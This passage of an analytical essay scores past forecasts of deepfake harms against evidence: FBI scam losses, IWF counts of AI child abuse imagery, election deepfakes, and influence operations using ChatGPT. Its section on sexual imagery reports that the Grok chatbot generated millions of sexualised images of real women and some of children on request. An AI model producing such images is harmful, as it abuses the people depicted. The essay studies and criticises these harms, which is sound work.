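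The figures can't yet show a trend. KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026) describes the FBI's 2025 report as the first to detail AI-related losses, and the FBI's tables for people aged 60 and over mark the label as "not captured" in 2023 and 2024. This conflicts with Raza, who writes that the FBI has flagged synthetic-media incidents since 2022 and that such complaints have grown more than tenfold, a claim the FBI's label cannot support.

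### The Internet Watch Foundation's count of videos

The IWF identified 13 AI-generated videos of child sexual abuse in 2024 and 3,443 in 2025, according to its *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Videos*. That is a 265-fold increase. An IWF press release, *AI becoming ‘child sexual abuse machine’ adding to ‘dangerous’ record levels* (2026), used a slightly earlier count and called the 26,362% rise "frightening".

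Some of that increase could come from a change in how analysts search. According to the IWF's *Our Methodology and Data Standards*, material reaches the hotline through outside reports, including from children, and through searches by its 17 analysts. One webpage can hold hundreds or thousands of images. If analysts learn of a single site full of AI videos, the annual count can jump even if offenders made most of the videos in earlier years. The IWF warns that the video total depends partly on where its analysts look and what the public reports.

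A general increase in the hotline's work explains very little of the 265-fold rise in AI videos. The IWF's *Internet Watch Foundation Annual Report 2025* gives 311,610 confirmed reports of all kinds, only 7% more than the 291,273 for 2024 in heise online's *Watchdog*. Reports containing realistic AI imagery rose about 2.5-fold, from 193 to 491, while the number of AI videos per such report rose about 104-fold, from 0.07 to 7. Multiplying these two increases gives the 265-fold rise, so most of it came from finding more videos in each report. Either new video generators or the discovery of a few large collections would produce that pattern.

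Other ways of counting give very different growth rates. The IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high as public backs clampdown* (2026) counts 8,029 AI images and videos in 2025, only 14% more than in 2024. The IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* counts 4,586 still images in 2025, and the two-year total of 15,036 items implies about 7,000 in 2024, so stills fell by roughly a third. Analysts told the IWF that offenders seemed to be moving from stills to video, though the hotline does not record this. The number of images then rose again, with the IWF assessing 6,310 AI images in the first half of 2026, according to bdnews24.com's *AI-generated child sexual abuse images in first half of 2026 already exceed* (2026).

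The unit and the counting rule matter just as much over shorter periods. The Japan Times reported that from the first half of 2024 to the first half of 2025, webpages with AI material rose from 42 to 210, while the videos on them rose from 2 to 1,286. Heise online gave 245 AI reports for 2024, but the IWF's later comparison uses 193, apparently because it includes only realistic imagery. Comparing the 491 reports of 2025 with 245 instead of 193 would understate the rise as 100% rather than 154%.

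A large real increase in AI videos is still very likely. The IWF's analysts first met such videos in early 2024, and they describe the first fully synthetic one as more like a choppy series of photos. Much better tools became widely available the next year. But 265-fold is a bad estimate of how much the harm grew, because it rests on a starting count of 13. If analysts had found 40 videos in 2024, the same 2025 total would have been an 86-fold rise. AI's share of the criminal material the IWF assessed in 2025 is probably more useful to a forecaster. It was 5.4% for videos and 1% for still images.

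Those shares may be too low. According to the IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026), analysts often recognise synthetic material only because they already know the victims it shows, so they could easily mistake a fake image of an unfamiliar child for a photograph. For a more consistent measure, analysts would need to spend the same number of hours on the same sites each quarter and recheck a random sample of the files they had classed as real.

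The count also excludes adults, and the published figures don't show who made the material. Raza uses the count as evidence about images that people make of their peers, but 44% of the AI stills show children aged 7 to 10, which doesn't fit well with teenagers faking pictures of classmates. Reports from children are more relevant to that problem. In the first half of 2026, the IWF's removal service for under-18s received 420 reports of images that the children believed to be fake, compared with 397 in all of 2025, according to the CADE Project's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK*. Some of these images may have been edited without AI.

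### How news-based databases repeat the forecasters' bias

The AI Incident Database is an open collection of documented AI harms and near-misses. It is useful for confirming that a particular case happened, and Raza cites it only for that. Its editors choose which cases to include, so the number of entries does not show how common a harm is.

News coverage is the first source of selection bias. Raza points out that one manipulated video of a head of state brings international coverage, policy hearings and calls for research proposals, whereas the public mostly learns of fake nudes and scam calls from totals in periodic reports. Suppose that in one year people make 10 fakes of politicians and 1,000 of schoolchildren, and newspapers cover 90% of the political ones and 1% of the others. A database built from the news will hold 9 cases involving politicians and 10 involving schoolchildren, so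 the two problems will look about equally common even though fakes of schoolchildren are a hundred times as common.

Forecasters read the same news that supplies the database's incidents. If that news leads them to rank political fakes first, checking their ranking against the database gives them credit for agreeing with what they read. The database can also show a crime declining while it spreads, because journalists report the first company to lose millions in a faked video call but may ignore the fiftieth.

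The preference for drama makes these databases more useful for testing dramatic forecasts. Journalists would be unlikely to miss a deepfake that plainly reversed a national election, so finding no such case in the news is good evidence that none occurred. But finding no school cases in a particular region is very weak evidence that there were none, because nobody may have looked.

### AI present, or AI causing additional harm

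Suppose thieves take 100 bicycles a year from the station with bolt cutters. Cordless grinders then go on sale, and the next year thieves take 120 bicycles, 70 of them with grinders. If nothing else changed, grinders caused only 20 of those 70 thefts, because thieves would have taken the other 50 bicycles with bolt cutters. The FBI and the IWF both publish figures for AI that are equivalent to the 70, counting all the cases that involved AI.

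The gap between the harm that involves AI and the harm that AI adds depends on the crime. The FBI attributes most cryptocurrency investment fraud to organised groups in Southeast Asia that force trafficking victims to run the scams. If a chatbot writes messages that a captive worker used to write, the scam involves AI, but the person scammed loses the same amount. AI adds harm if the group can hold more conversations at once or fool people who would have seen through the old script. The gap is probably smaller for fake sexual images. The IWF describes websites that need only one picture of a child to produce an abuse video, and most people who use them could not have made such a video by hand.

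Raza considers the objection that deepfakes are not the main problem, since scams work by manipulating people and fake nudes spread because of how platforms and peer groups behave. Raza replies that voice-clone scams were less common before consumer voice tools existed. This is weak evidence against the objection, because the number of voice-clone scams was bound to rise once people could clone voices. A better measure is whether families lost more to false emergencies of every kind.

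The FBI's tables allow a rough check. People aged 60 and over reported losing $389 million in 2024 and $584 million in 2025 to confidence and romance fraud, which includes false family emergencies. Reported AI-related losses in that category across all age groups totaled $19 million in 2025. Even if scammers would have gotten none of that money without AI, it would account for only about a tenth of the $195 million rise. AI could have caused more of the rise only if victims usually failed to notice or mention it, or if it helped scammers in ways victims couldn't see.

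Better evidence would start with the total number of cases of each crime, whatever tools the criminals used, which would show whether AI cases added to the others or replaced them. Comparing totals gives stronger evidence when a tool reaches some places before others, or when a government removes it. The UK, for example, is banning nudification tools. If children's reports of faked images fall after the ban but their reports of real ones do not, the tools were probably adding harm.

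Experiments can measure uplift, which is how much a tool raises a person's chance of success. Researchers could give a chatbot to one random group of volunteers and only ordinary software to another, then compare how often each group's test messages fool people who have agreed to take part. Offenders' accounts and messages can also show which work AI replaced. The IWF quotes a dark-web user who expects to make whole films within a year or two, with "no skills with editing or tech". That suggests more people could become offenders, but it is only a forecast.

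A resolution rule should therefore specify which kind of harm counts. "Criminals will use AI to commit fraud" comes true once enough fraud cases involve AI, while testing "AI will increase fraud" requires an estimate of how much fraud would have happened without it.

### Money, victims and trust

Different harms can't simply be added up. The FBI's tables for 2025 list 135 AI-related complaints about business email compromise, with losses of $30.3 million, and 214 about crimes against children, with losses of $9,866. Measured in dollars, the business cases were about 3,000 times as serious, which hardly anyone would accept.

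Measuring harm in money also gives more weight to victims who have more to lose. People who gave their age as 60 or over filed 14% of the AI-related complaints and reported 39% of the losses. Those aged 17 or younger filed 1.6% of the complaints and reported about 0.01% of the losses. Counting people avoids this problem, but it gives someone who lost $50 the same weight as a child whose image may circulate for years.

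Trust has no natural unit. Researchers can survey people about whether they believe what they see, but the answers may change because of actual fakes, warnings about fakes, or things unrelated to AI. The IWF mentions the "liar's dividend", which is the benefit offenders get when public awareness of fakes makes real evidence easier to deny. Some of that awareness comes from the forecasts. A scorer who counts all lost trust as harm done by deepfakes may therefore treat an effect of the forecasters' own warnings as evidence that they were right. The categories of harm also overlap, since a teenager blackmailed with a fake nude may lose money, suffer abuse and stop trusting people.

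A single total needs an exchange rate, such as a dollar value for each victim, and the choice of rate largely determines the result. Calculating the rate at which the order would change is more informative. In the FBI's example, the complaints about children outweigh the business complaints if each involves non-financial harm worth more than about $141,000. People who disagree about the order can then see that they disagree about whether the harm exceeds that value.

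Scorers can judge most forecasts without converting one kind of harm into another. They can check predicted losses in dollars and predicted victim numbers by counting victims. They can also rank two harms when one is larger on every measure, because no choice of weights would reverse the order. When different measures give different rankings, scorers should report a separate result for each. A forecaster who ranked investment fraud above fake nudes could then be right about the money and wrong about the number of children harmed.

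## Scoring forecasts about elections and propaganda

The effects of misuse are easier to check in elections than in most areas, because elections have dates, journalists watch them closely, and a forgery that changed a national result would probably leave traces in polls, court cases and news reports. The forecasts are harder to score because few specified the size of the effect. Most predicted that people would use deepfakes in politics, or that the results could be grave.

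### What the forecasters wrote

Chesney and Citron circulated their law review article *Deep Fakes* in July 2018 and published it in 2019. They wrote that well-made, well-timed forgeries were "bound to tip an outcome sooner or later" in an election, and they expected deepfakes to "disrupt diplomatic relations". They were more cautious about public panic, writing only that deepfakes "increase the chances" of one. They did not say when any of this would happen.

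Chesney and Citron's most original forecast was that people would find it easier to deny real recordings once the public knew about fakes. They called this the liar's dividend and noted that it grows as efforts to educate people about deepfakes succeed.

In September 2019, Paul Barrett of New York University's Stern School of Business published *Disinformation and the 2020 Election*, which listed predictions for that election. In a summary for The Conversation, Barrett wrote that the Russians would spread disinformation again, Iran was most likely to imitate them, Americans would produce most of the false content, and deepfakes were "likely to surface next year". According to VentureBeat (2019), the report also predicted false information meant to stop people from voting and more work for firms that sell disinformation.

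Press coverage changed the strength of the deepfake prediction. VentureBeat wrote that more such videos "may begin to circulate". Common Dreams wrote in *New Report Warns of Deepfakes and Social Media Disinformation Campaigns* (2019) that they "will be unleashed across the media landscape", and Abril (2019) also used "will" in *Instagram, WhatsApp, and Deepfakes May Threaten 2020 U.S. Presidential Election*. Someone scoring the report from press coverage could therefore use either "may" or "will", but Barrett's "likely" is the fairest wording to score.

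In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs, and withheld the full version for fear of misuse. Its announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), listed four misuses that the company could imagine: misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive or fake social media posts, and spam or phishing. It gave no probabilities. But OpenAI released the model in stages over the next nine months because of these risks, which implies that it thought harm was possible within that time.

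The World Economic Forum's two-year ranking, with misinformation and disinformation first, is based on a September 2023 survey of more than 1,400 experts, policymakers and business leaders (*Global Risks 2024*, 2024). *These are the 3 biggest emerging risks the world is facing* (World Economic Forum, 2024) quotes the accompanying forecast that false information "may radically disrupt electoral processes in several economies". Another World Economic Forum article (2024) quotes a firmer prediction, that "foreign and domestic actors alike" would use false information to widen social divides. The category covers every kind of false information, although people often cite the ranking as a warning about deepfakes. The same respondents ranked the adverse outcomes of AI separately, in 29th place.

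### Three election years

The 2018 US midterms produced few incidents to score forecasts against. NYU Stern noted that there had not been much interference on election day. No deepfake met the terms of that year's bet.

A month before the 2020 vote, NPR's *Where Are The Deepfakes In This Presidential Election?* (2020) found few, notably a clip of Joe Biden sticking out his tongue, which President Trump tweeted. Researchers told NPR that selective editing and plain lies worked well enough that nobody needed deepfakes. A commentator quoted by Common Dreams had predicted, "The video drops on November 2," but no such video appeared that day. Other experts had expected this. CNET's *Deepfakes’ biggest threat to the 2020 US election isn’t what you’d think* (2020) reported in May that experts thought a candidate deepfake was unlikely to disrupt the vote, and worried more about the effect of people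 knowing that such fakes existed.

Barrett's other predictions were largely accurate. In October 2020 US officials blamed Iran for threatening emails sent to Democratic voters in the name of the Proud Boys, a far-right group. That summer two American activists arranged about 85,000 robocalls, which falsely warned that postal voting would expose people to the police and debt collectors. The biggest false story of the election, that Democrats had stolen it, came from the president and his supporters.

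In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan reviewed all 78 cases in *Wired* magazine's database of AI use in 2024 elections worldwide. They found no intent to deceive in 39 of them. For example, a candidate with laryngitis used a clone of his own voice, and Venezuelan journalists used AI presenters to avoid government retribution. Four of the 39 deceptive cases were financial scams that used a politician's face, which leaves 35 attempts at political deception.

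Kapoor and Narayanan then estimated that making each deceptive item without AI, by hiring a video editor or a voice actor, would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars. They also cite a count by the News Literacy Project, an American non-profit, in which "cheap fakes" made with ordinary editing or false captions appeared seven times as often as AI content, so removing every AI item would have left seven-eighths of the fakes. In Bangladesh, cheap fakes were more than 20 times as common as AI content.

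The database has the weaknesses of any collection built from news. Seventy-eight cases is very few for a year in which half the world voted, and a similar list by the German Marshall Fund had 133. Kapoor and Narayanan had also predicted before the elections that AI would not cause a flood of misinformation, so they were judging their own forecast. Their cost estimate also covers only one item at a time. A few hundred dollars is trivial for a single video, but it adds up if it has to be spent on each of 10,000 versions of a message, all in different voices. Still, the forecasts they were testing were mostly about a single devastating video, so a per-item estimate suits them.

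### What a deepfake adds to an ordinary lie

The election warnings assumed that a fake video would convince people of claims they would doubt in writing. WashU's *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds* describes two experiments that tested this in autumn 2020 on a representative sample of 5,724 Americans. In the first, people scrolled through a feed of real news about the Democratic primary. Some feeds also contained an invented scandal about Senator Elizabeth Warren, presented as a deepfake video, an audio clip, a text story or a skit. Others contained an attack ad or only the real news.

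The video deceived 42% of the people who saw it, the audio 44% and the text 42%. The video also lowered opinions of Warren about as much as an ordinary attack ad did. If the six groups were about the same size, the margin of error on the difference between any two is about four points, so a small advantage for video could have gone undetected, but not a large one.

In the second experiment, people tried to pick out the fakes among eight clips. They did worst on a fake clip of Hillary Clinton making a dull point about tax, which 21% identified correctly, and best on a fake clip of Donald Trump announcing his resignation, which 89% identified correctly. This weakens the standard scenario, because viewers were most suspicious of the kind of shocking confession that forecasters had in mind.

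These results are six years old, and today's fakes are better. The experiments also showed people a clip once, in a survey, whereas a real forgery might come from a friend the night before the vote. But the 42% for plain text is the more worrying number, because it suggests that many people will believe an invented scandal however it reaches them, so a deepfake adds less.

*Generative Propaganda* reports similar findings from interviews with 72 people. In Taiwan, the researchers interviewed fact-checkers, officials and other defenders around the January 2024 election. In India, they interviewed both defenders and the consultants and influencers who make political content. Defenders in both places had expected deceptive attacks on candidates but saw few. Indian creators wanted to persuade more than to deceive, and often made their use of AI obvious to protect themselves from lawsuits and embarrassment.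 Taiwan's defenders worried more about campaigns that made an opinion look more widespread than it was. AI helped these campaigns translate messages and reword them many times, so that the copies seemed to come from different people.

Creators have an obvious reason to describe their own work as harmless. The researchers interviewed no creators in Taiwan, so the study's account of operations against the island comes from the people trying to detect those operations. That account is better evidence of the defenders' mistakes than of what the attackers did.

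### Slovakia, New Hampshire and the war in Ukraine

A handful of cases might still show that a single fake can matter. Critics of the sceptics most often cite an audio recording from Slovakia in which Michal Šimečka, the leader of a liberal party, seemed to discuss rigging a parliamentary election. It appeared in September 2023, during the two days of media silence before the vote. Chesney and Citron had described just this timing, with a fake released late enough to spread without an effective answer. Šimečka's party lost to Robert Fico's by about five percentage points.

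The recording could have reversed the order of the two parties only if it made about 2.5% of all voters switch from Šimečka to Fico, or about one in eight of the people who would otherwise have chosen Šimečka's party. That is possible, but it would be a large effect for one clip. Some people point out that Fico did better than the polls suggested, but two exit polls, taken after people had voted, also put Šimečka ahead, so pollsters were missing some of Fico's support for reasons unrelated to the clip. Measuring the clip's effect would have required questioning the same voters before and after they heard it. Raza treats the case as the closest thing to a counterexample and observes that it was audio, while most detection research concerned video. The evidence shows only that the clip's effect is unknown and was probably not decisive.

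In January 2024, about 20,000 New Hampshire residents got a call in which an AI clone of President Biden's voice urged them to skip the state's primary. Biden won, so the call cannot have changed the winner, though it may have kept some people at home. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay points out that the call worked only on people who believed the president was phoning them personally, and that a voice impersonator could have recorded it just as well. A robocall campaign in 2020 reached about four times as many people without AI.

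Fake videos and speeches of wartime leaders appear to have had very little effect. In March 2022 hackers put a video on a Ukrainian broadcaster's website in which President Zelensky seemed to tell soldiers to lay down their arms. The video was crude, Zelensky answered it the same day, and there are no reports of units surrendering because of it. In June 2023 several Russian stations near the border carried a fake speech in which President Putin declared martial law, and the Kremlin soon denied it. In both cases, breaking into a broadcaster was a greater achievement than making the fake. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that distribution is the main obstacle for propagandists, and that AI does nothing to make it easier.

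The nearest thing to a panic was a sell-off in shares. *Generative Propaganda* mentions that a 2023 image of an explosion at the Pentagon set it off, and that the market quickly recovered.

### Is anyone collecting the liar's dividend?

People have tried to dismiss real evidence as fake, as Chesney and Citron predicted. In 2023 Tesla's lawyers told a California court that recorded statements by Elon Musk might be deepfakes, and the judge rejected the argument. In August 2024 Donald Trump wrote that a photograph of a real crowd greeting Kamala Harris was AI-generated. It is harder to test whether the liar gains anything from such claims.

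Some of the eight clips in the WashU experiments were genuine, and partisans on both sides were more likely to dismiss the ones they disliked. Half of Republicans but only 20% of Democrats believed leaked footage of Barack Obama hinting at a deal with Russia's president after an election. When the clip showed Trump urging caution about COVID-19, 81% of Republicans and 58% of Democrats believed it.

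So a politician who calls a real recording a deepfake will find people ready to agree, but they are largely supporters, who might have found another excuse if deepfakes did not exist. The experiment also asked people to look for fakes, which probably made them more suspicious than they are at home. To isolate the liar's dividend, researchers would have to show everyone the same true scandal, have the politician call it a deepfake to one group and deny it in some ordinary way to another, and compare the politician's support. They would also have to vary how much people had heard about deepfakes beforehand, since Chesney and Citron claim that awareness makes the denial work better.

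### From GPT-2 to the 2026 midterms

When OpenAI released the full GPT-2 in November 2019, it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". Researchers at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda for four ideologies, but this demonstrated capability rather than actual misuse. People surveyed by Cornell researchers rated the credibility of the full model's text at 6.91 out of 10 and the next largest model's at 6.72, so withholding the full model had made little difference to how credible GPT-2's text could be. Similar fears arose when Meta released LLaMA in 2023, but Kapoor and Narayanan know of no large-scale persuasion of voters traced to it.

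The misuse on OpenAI's list did occur with later models. In October 2026 OpenAI reported banning accounts behind Russian and Iranian influence campaigns (The Record, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, 2026). The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and placed or republished nearly 100 articles under those names in about a dozen outlets. The Russian operators ran a front research centre in Latin America, apparently staffed by locals who did not know whom they worked for, and used ChatGPT to forge documents that looked leaked. Some of the Russian claims spread far enough that officials denied them, but the Iranians' AI-written comments drew little attention.

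Those are fake articles, impersonation and fake posts, three of the four items from 2019. But the most successful parts were the front organisation and the placement in real outlets, both of which propagandists used long before language models existed.

In the 2026 midterms, the most visible users of AI were the campaigns. Deck reported that spending to promote AI-generated ads rose 3,000-fold, but it started from at most about $62,000, so the growth rate is not very informative. The 2026 total does show that AI had become a normal campaign tool. Even if the ads did not sway voters, as Javaid reported, that is weak evidence against the warnings, which were about anonymous forgeries rather than sponsored ads. A month after an election is also early to rule out a covert forgery.

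### The verdicts

The table applies the five verdicts to the main claims. Undated claims do not count towards anyone's accuracy.

| Forecast | Deadline | Verdict | Closest event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chesney and Citron: a deepfake will tip an election | None | Has not happened (open) | Slovak recording, effect unknown |
| Chesney and Citron: deepfakes will disrupt diplomacy | None | Has not happened (open) | Forged documents that officials had to deny |
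| Chesney and Citron: deepfakes make a public panic more likely | None | Happened in another form | Pentagon image and a brief fall in shares |
| Chesney and Citron: people will call genuine recordings fake | None | Happened as described | Tesla's argument in court |
| Barrett: deepfakes of candidates are likely to surface | 2020 | Happened as described | Clip of Biden's tongue |
| Barrett: Iran will join Russia | 2020 | Happened as described | Threatening emails to voters |
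| Barrett: domestic falsehoods will outweigh foreign ones | 2020 | Happened as described | Claims of a stolen election |
| OpenAI: language models could produce fake articles and posts | 2019, implied by the staged release | Happened later | Iranian articles under invented names |
| World Economic Forum: false information may radically disrupt several countries' elections | January 2026 | Has not happened | Romania's annulled vote |

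Barrett's record looks excellent partly because some of the predictions were easy to get right. The deepfake forecast gets a good Brier score because Barrett had not said how much harm the videos would do, so a clip of a man sticking out his tongue counted. Most of the other predictions extended what Russia and American partisans had already done in 2016 and 2018. A forecaster who predicted only that the same things would happen again would have matched most of them, though naming Iran took some judgment.

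Romania is the strongest evidence for the World Economic Forum's forecast. In December 2024, the country's constitutional court annulled the first round of a presidential election after intelligence reports of a coordinated TikTok campaign for the winner. This was a radical disruption, although how many votes the campaign moved is disputed and deepfakes were not central to it. The Forum also forecast disruption in several countries, and Romania is only one. The forecast can't be given a Brier score because it used "may" instead of a probability.

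Ranking misinformation first is harder to defend. Interstate armed conflict was also in the top five, and the war in Ukraine alone killed many tens of thousands of people in the two years the ranking covered. Misinformation could come first only if it were blamed for a large share of those deaths, or if lost trust counted for a great deal. In *These are the top 10 risks in 2026*, Elsner (2026) reports that respondents still ranked misinformation and disinformation second for the next two years, behind confrontation over trade and investment.

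Almost no entries belong under "happened without being forecast". For example, Chesney and Citron mentioned, in half a sentence, fakes that show somebody endorsing a politician, and in 2024 Trump shared a fake image of Taylor Swift endorsing him. But their list was so long that almost any misuse would have matched something on it, and an election official who read it in 2019 would have had little idea which items to prepare for.

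### How the sceptics did

Hwang (2020), in *Deepfakes*, a report for NATO's strategic communications centre in Riga, argued that the threat was real but narrower than people supposed. Propagandists already had "cheapfakes", made without AI, that worked, and a good deepfake still needed data, expertise and processors costing thousands of dollars. Hwang's claim about the size of the threat has held up very well, but the explanation has held up less well. Hwang expected the balance to shift as the tools became cheap. By 2024 they were nearly free, yet cheapfakes still outnumbered AI fakes by seven to one in the American count. Kapoor and Narayanan have a better explanation, which is that people accept falsehoods that suit what they already believe, so a propagandist gains little from realism even when it is cheap.

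Hwang's second claim, in a July 2020 paper for a Georgetown University centre, was that detection could keep crude deepfakes "largely at bay", because popular tools leave many samples for training detectors. Crude deepfakes did stay a minor problem in elections, but apparently not for the reason Hwang gave, since Raza's review of the 2024 cases found that people, not detectors, had exposed them. There was already reason to doubt detection in 2019, when OpenAI's own detector caught about 95% of GPT-2's text and the company did not think that good enough for use on its own. Suppose the detector had also flagged 5% of human writing, and that one post in 100 came from the model. Among 10,000 posts, it would have flagged 95 machine-written ones and 495 human ones, so 84% of the flagged posts would have been written by humans.

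The third claim was that tailored deepfakes by technically sophisticated actors would be "the greater threat over time". It has no date, so it remains open, but the evidence so far is against it. A voice actor could have made the New Hampshire call. The Zelensky video came from people capable of hacking a broadcaster, and it was still crude. In 2026 the Russian and Iranian operators were using a commercial chatbot that anyone can subscribe to. The best tailored fake would be one that nobody has recognised, so a list of known cases cannot rule it out. To be the greater threat, however, such a fake would have had to change something important without leaving any other sign.

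Two of Hwang's technical assumptions proved wrong. Hwang thought that for the foreseeable future deepfakes would depend on human scriptwriters and would work poorly on people with little footage online. Language models now write the scripts, and some abusive tools need only a single photograph. The second error mattered little for a forecast about presidents, who always have plenty of footage, but it would have badly misled a school. But Hwang also warned that deepfakes might distract from "swarms of false identities" run by conversational software, which is close to what Taiwan's defenders later described.

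Other sceptics argued that public awareness had weakened deepfakes. Stanford CIS's *All's Clear for Deepfakes*, a reply to such views, quotes the Russia specialist Keir Giles calling deepfakes the "dog that never barked", because people expected them so much that they "no longer have the power to shock". If Giles was right, forecasters' warnings were part of the reason deepfakes did less harm than predicted.

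### Did the warnings prevent the harm?

Many people acted on the warnings. The US military's Cyber Command reportedly cut off the internet access of Russia's main troll company for a few days around the 2018 midterms. Facebook, Twitter and Reddit had adopted rules against deceptive deepfakes by early 2020, and by 2024 at least 39 American states had passed or were considering laws on political deepfakes. Late in the 2024 campaign, Google and OpenAI stopped their chatbots from answering questions about the election. Ukraine's government told the public to expect a fake surrender by Zelensky two weeks before it appeared. The Indian creators who avoided deception for fear of lawsuits and embarrassment are perhaps the best evidence, since they had the tools and explained why they held back. But libel law and concern for reputation existed before anyone warned about deepfakes, so the creators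 may have held back even without the warnings.

Raza gives three reasons to doubt that preparation kept 2024 quiet. First, people rather than automated detectors caught the known fakes. Users and journalists identified a video that recreated Indonesia's dead dictator Suharto, fact-checkers used context to flag the Slovak recording, and investigators traced the New Hampshire call through reporting and subpoenas. Second, the big platforms' transparency reports describe rule enforcement but do not show detectors working at the scale needed to protect several national elections. Third, there is no record of detection suppressing a fake that would otherwise have done the damage.

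The first two grounds are convincing about detection software, which is Raza's subject. The third relies on the lack of a record of suppressed deepfakes, but deterrence wouldn't leave such a record, because a propagandist who decides that a deepfake isn't worth the risk never makes one. Raza is right that whoever claims the credit has the burden of proof, but the missing record is evidence against blocking and only weak evidence about deterrence.

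A better argument is that political deepfakes were already rare in 2018, before the platforms had rules against them, so something else must have kept them rare then. The simplest explanation is that ordinary lies were good enough, which would also explain why deepfakes were rare in 2020 and 2024. Warnings probably helped in particular cases, such as the Zelensky deepfake, but they are unlikely to be the main reason that no deepfake decided an election.

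The case that prevention worked is stronger for the Year 2000 computer problem than for deepfakes. Programmers had stored years as two digits, so software could read 2000 as 1900. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, the date passed with few serious failures, and people have argued ever since about whether the money was wasted. Unlike deepfake forecasters, engineers could test what would have happened without prevention, by setting the clock forward on an unrepaired machine, watching it fail, repairing it and running the test again. The effect of the repairs on whole countries is less certain, because Italy and Russia prepared much less and also had few serious failures. They may have depended less on computers, or received repaired software from abroad.

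For deepfakes, the nearest equivalent to setting the clock forward is an experiment on people who haven't been warned about them. The 2020 study comes closest. It found the video no more convincing than text, which suggests that there was little extra harm to prevent. A proper test would warn one random group about deepfakes, leave another unwarned, and a few weeks later show both groups the same fake as video and as text. If the warning lowered belief in the video much more than belief in the text, forecasters could claim some credit for reducing the harm. Researchers could also compare similar states before and after only some of them passed deepfake laws, counting cheapfakes as well in case propagandists switched tools. Internal messages from influence operations, which sometimes come out in leaks and indictments, would be even better evidence if they showed operators considering a deepfake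 and rejecting it for fear of exposure.

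## Scoring forecasts about fraud and sexual imagery

Forecasts about how deepfakes would harm private people have held up much better than forecasts about elections, and some are just as old. In *Deep Fakes*, the article that said a forgery was bound to tip an election, Chesney and Citron also predicted harms to individuals. They wrote that "in all likelihood" most victims of fake sex videos would be female. They described blackmailers who would use fakes to demand money or real nude pictures, known as sextortion, and suggested that a false kidnapping claim might raise more ransom if it included a recording of the supposed captive. They also quoted a user of the chat service Discord who had made a "pretty good" sex video of a girl from his high school, using about 380 photos from her social media accounts.

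### Fake sexual images

A year later, in *The State of Deepfakes*, Ajder, Patrini and colleagues (2019) counted 14,678 deepfake videos online, 84% more than seven months earlier, and found that 96% were pornographic. They worked for Deeptrace, a company that sold deepfake detection. In June and July 2019 they searched the ten most popular pornography sites, a group of sites devoted to deepfake pornography, and four video sites, including YouTube.

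This method probably missed a larger share of the non-pornographic videos than of the pornographic ones. Videos are easy to count on a site that hosts only deepfake pornography, while on YouTube the researchers looked only at channels that specialised in deepfakes. But they counted just 622 non-pornographic videos, and if the true number had been ten times as high, 69% of all the videos would still have been pornographic.

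Another figure in the report, that 99% of the people in the pornographic videos worked in entertainment, is much less reliable and doesn't show that ordinary women had little to fear. The researchers identified professions by taking names from the video titles and looking them up in Wikidata, a public database of well-known people and things that usually has no entry for someone like a classmate. They also searched only public websites, so the count left out pictures that people shared in private chats.

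The same report describes DeepNude, an app that turned one photo of a clothed woman, famous or not, into a fake nude in 30 seconds. It went on sale on 23 June 2019, and its creators withdrew it within days, after press coverage brought more visitors than their servers could handle. In an advertisement offering the business for sale, they claimed 95,464 active users for that month, a figure they had reason to exaggerate. Ajder and colleagues wrote that the software would "likely continue to spread and mutate like a virus". Two new services were already selling a version of it, one for a dollar a photo. Fortune (2019) quoted the prediction and then discussed fears about the coming presidential election.

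The prediction was right, and the best-known cases were in South Korean schools in 2024. Raza writes that they involved more than 500 schools and thousands of victims, and that over 80% of the suspects police identified were minors. The victim count is uncertain, because one of the news reports Raza cites gives an education ministry figure of only 799 students and 31 teachers for the year to October, or fewer than two reported victims per affected school. Many victims may never have told their school. The low average would also fit many separate incidents, each involving a few boys and a group chat, which are harder to police than one big operation.

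At the end of 2025, the same abuse began happening publicly on X, Elon Musk's social network, through Grok, a chatbot that his company xAI built into the site. According to The Daily Aus' *Grok created 3 million sexualised images in eleven days*, users found they could have Grok alter pictures of people with requests like "put her in a bikini". The New York Times (2026) found that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days and conservatively estimated that at least 1.8 million of them sexualised women. Authorities in Britain, India, Malaysia and the United States opened investigations. X restricted the feature on 14 January, but Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* adds that the separate Grok app reportedly still undressed people in pictures.

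The higher figure of 3 million comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, which took a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images Grok made over 11 days. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that AI-assisted analysis classed 12,995 of the sampled images as sexualised. Sampling error on the total is only about 30,000 images either way, so the total depends mainly on what the classifier counted as sexualised. The gap between 1.8 and 3 million is probably mostly a difference in definitions, since the higher figure also includes men and children. The group's estimate of 23,000 sexualised images of children is less certain, because it implies only about 100 such images in the sample, which gives a range of roughly 18,500 to 27,500 from sampling error alone. The number of victims can't be worked out from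 these figures, because one woman could be the subject of hundreds of pictures, and some users altered pictures of themselves.

Even at the lower estimate, Grok produced as many sexualised images in two hours as the number of pornographic deepfake videos Deeptrace had found on the public web in 2019, and offenders now had to do almost no work to make them. A still of somebody in a bikini is less serious than a pornographic video, but the comparison gives some idea of how fast production had grown.

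| Period | Tool | Photos of the victim | What the offender had to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Face-swap software | About 380 | Collect the photos and learn to run the software |
| 2019 | Online deepfake service | 250 | Place an order and wait two days |
| 2019 | DeepNude | 1 | Install an app and wait 30 seconds |
| 2025–26 | Grok | 1 | Type a short request |

Surveys give a better idea of how many people have been victims. Rebecca Umbach and colleagues surveyed more than 16,000 people in ten countries for a study published in 2024. Of these, 2.2% said they had been victims of deepfake pornography, and 1.8% admitted to making it, spreading it or doing something similar. Thorn, an American child-protection charity, reported in 2025 that one in 17 of the 13- to 20-year-olds it surveyed had been the subject of a deepfake nude. Careless answers could explain a good part of such low rates,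 but even half the 2.2% rate would mean a very large number of adult victims across the ten countries.

### Cloned voices and faces

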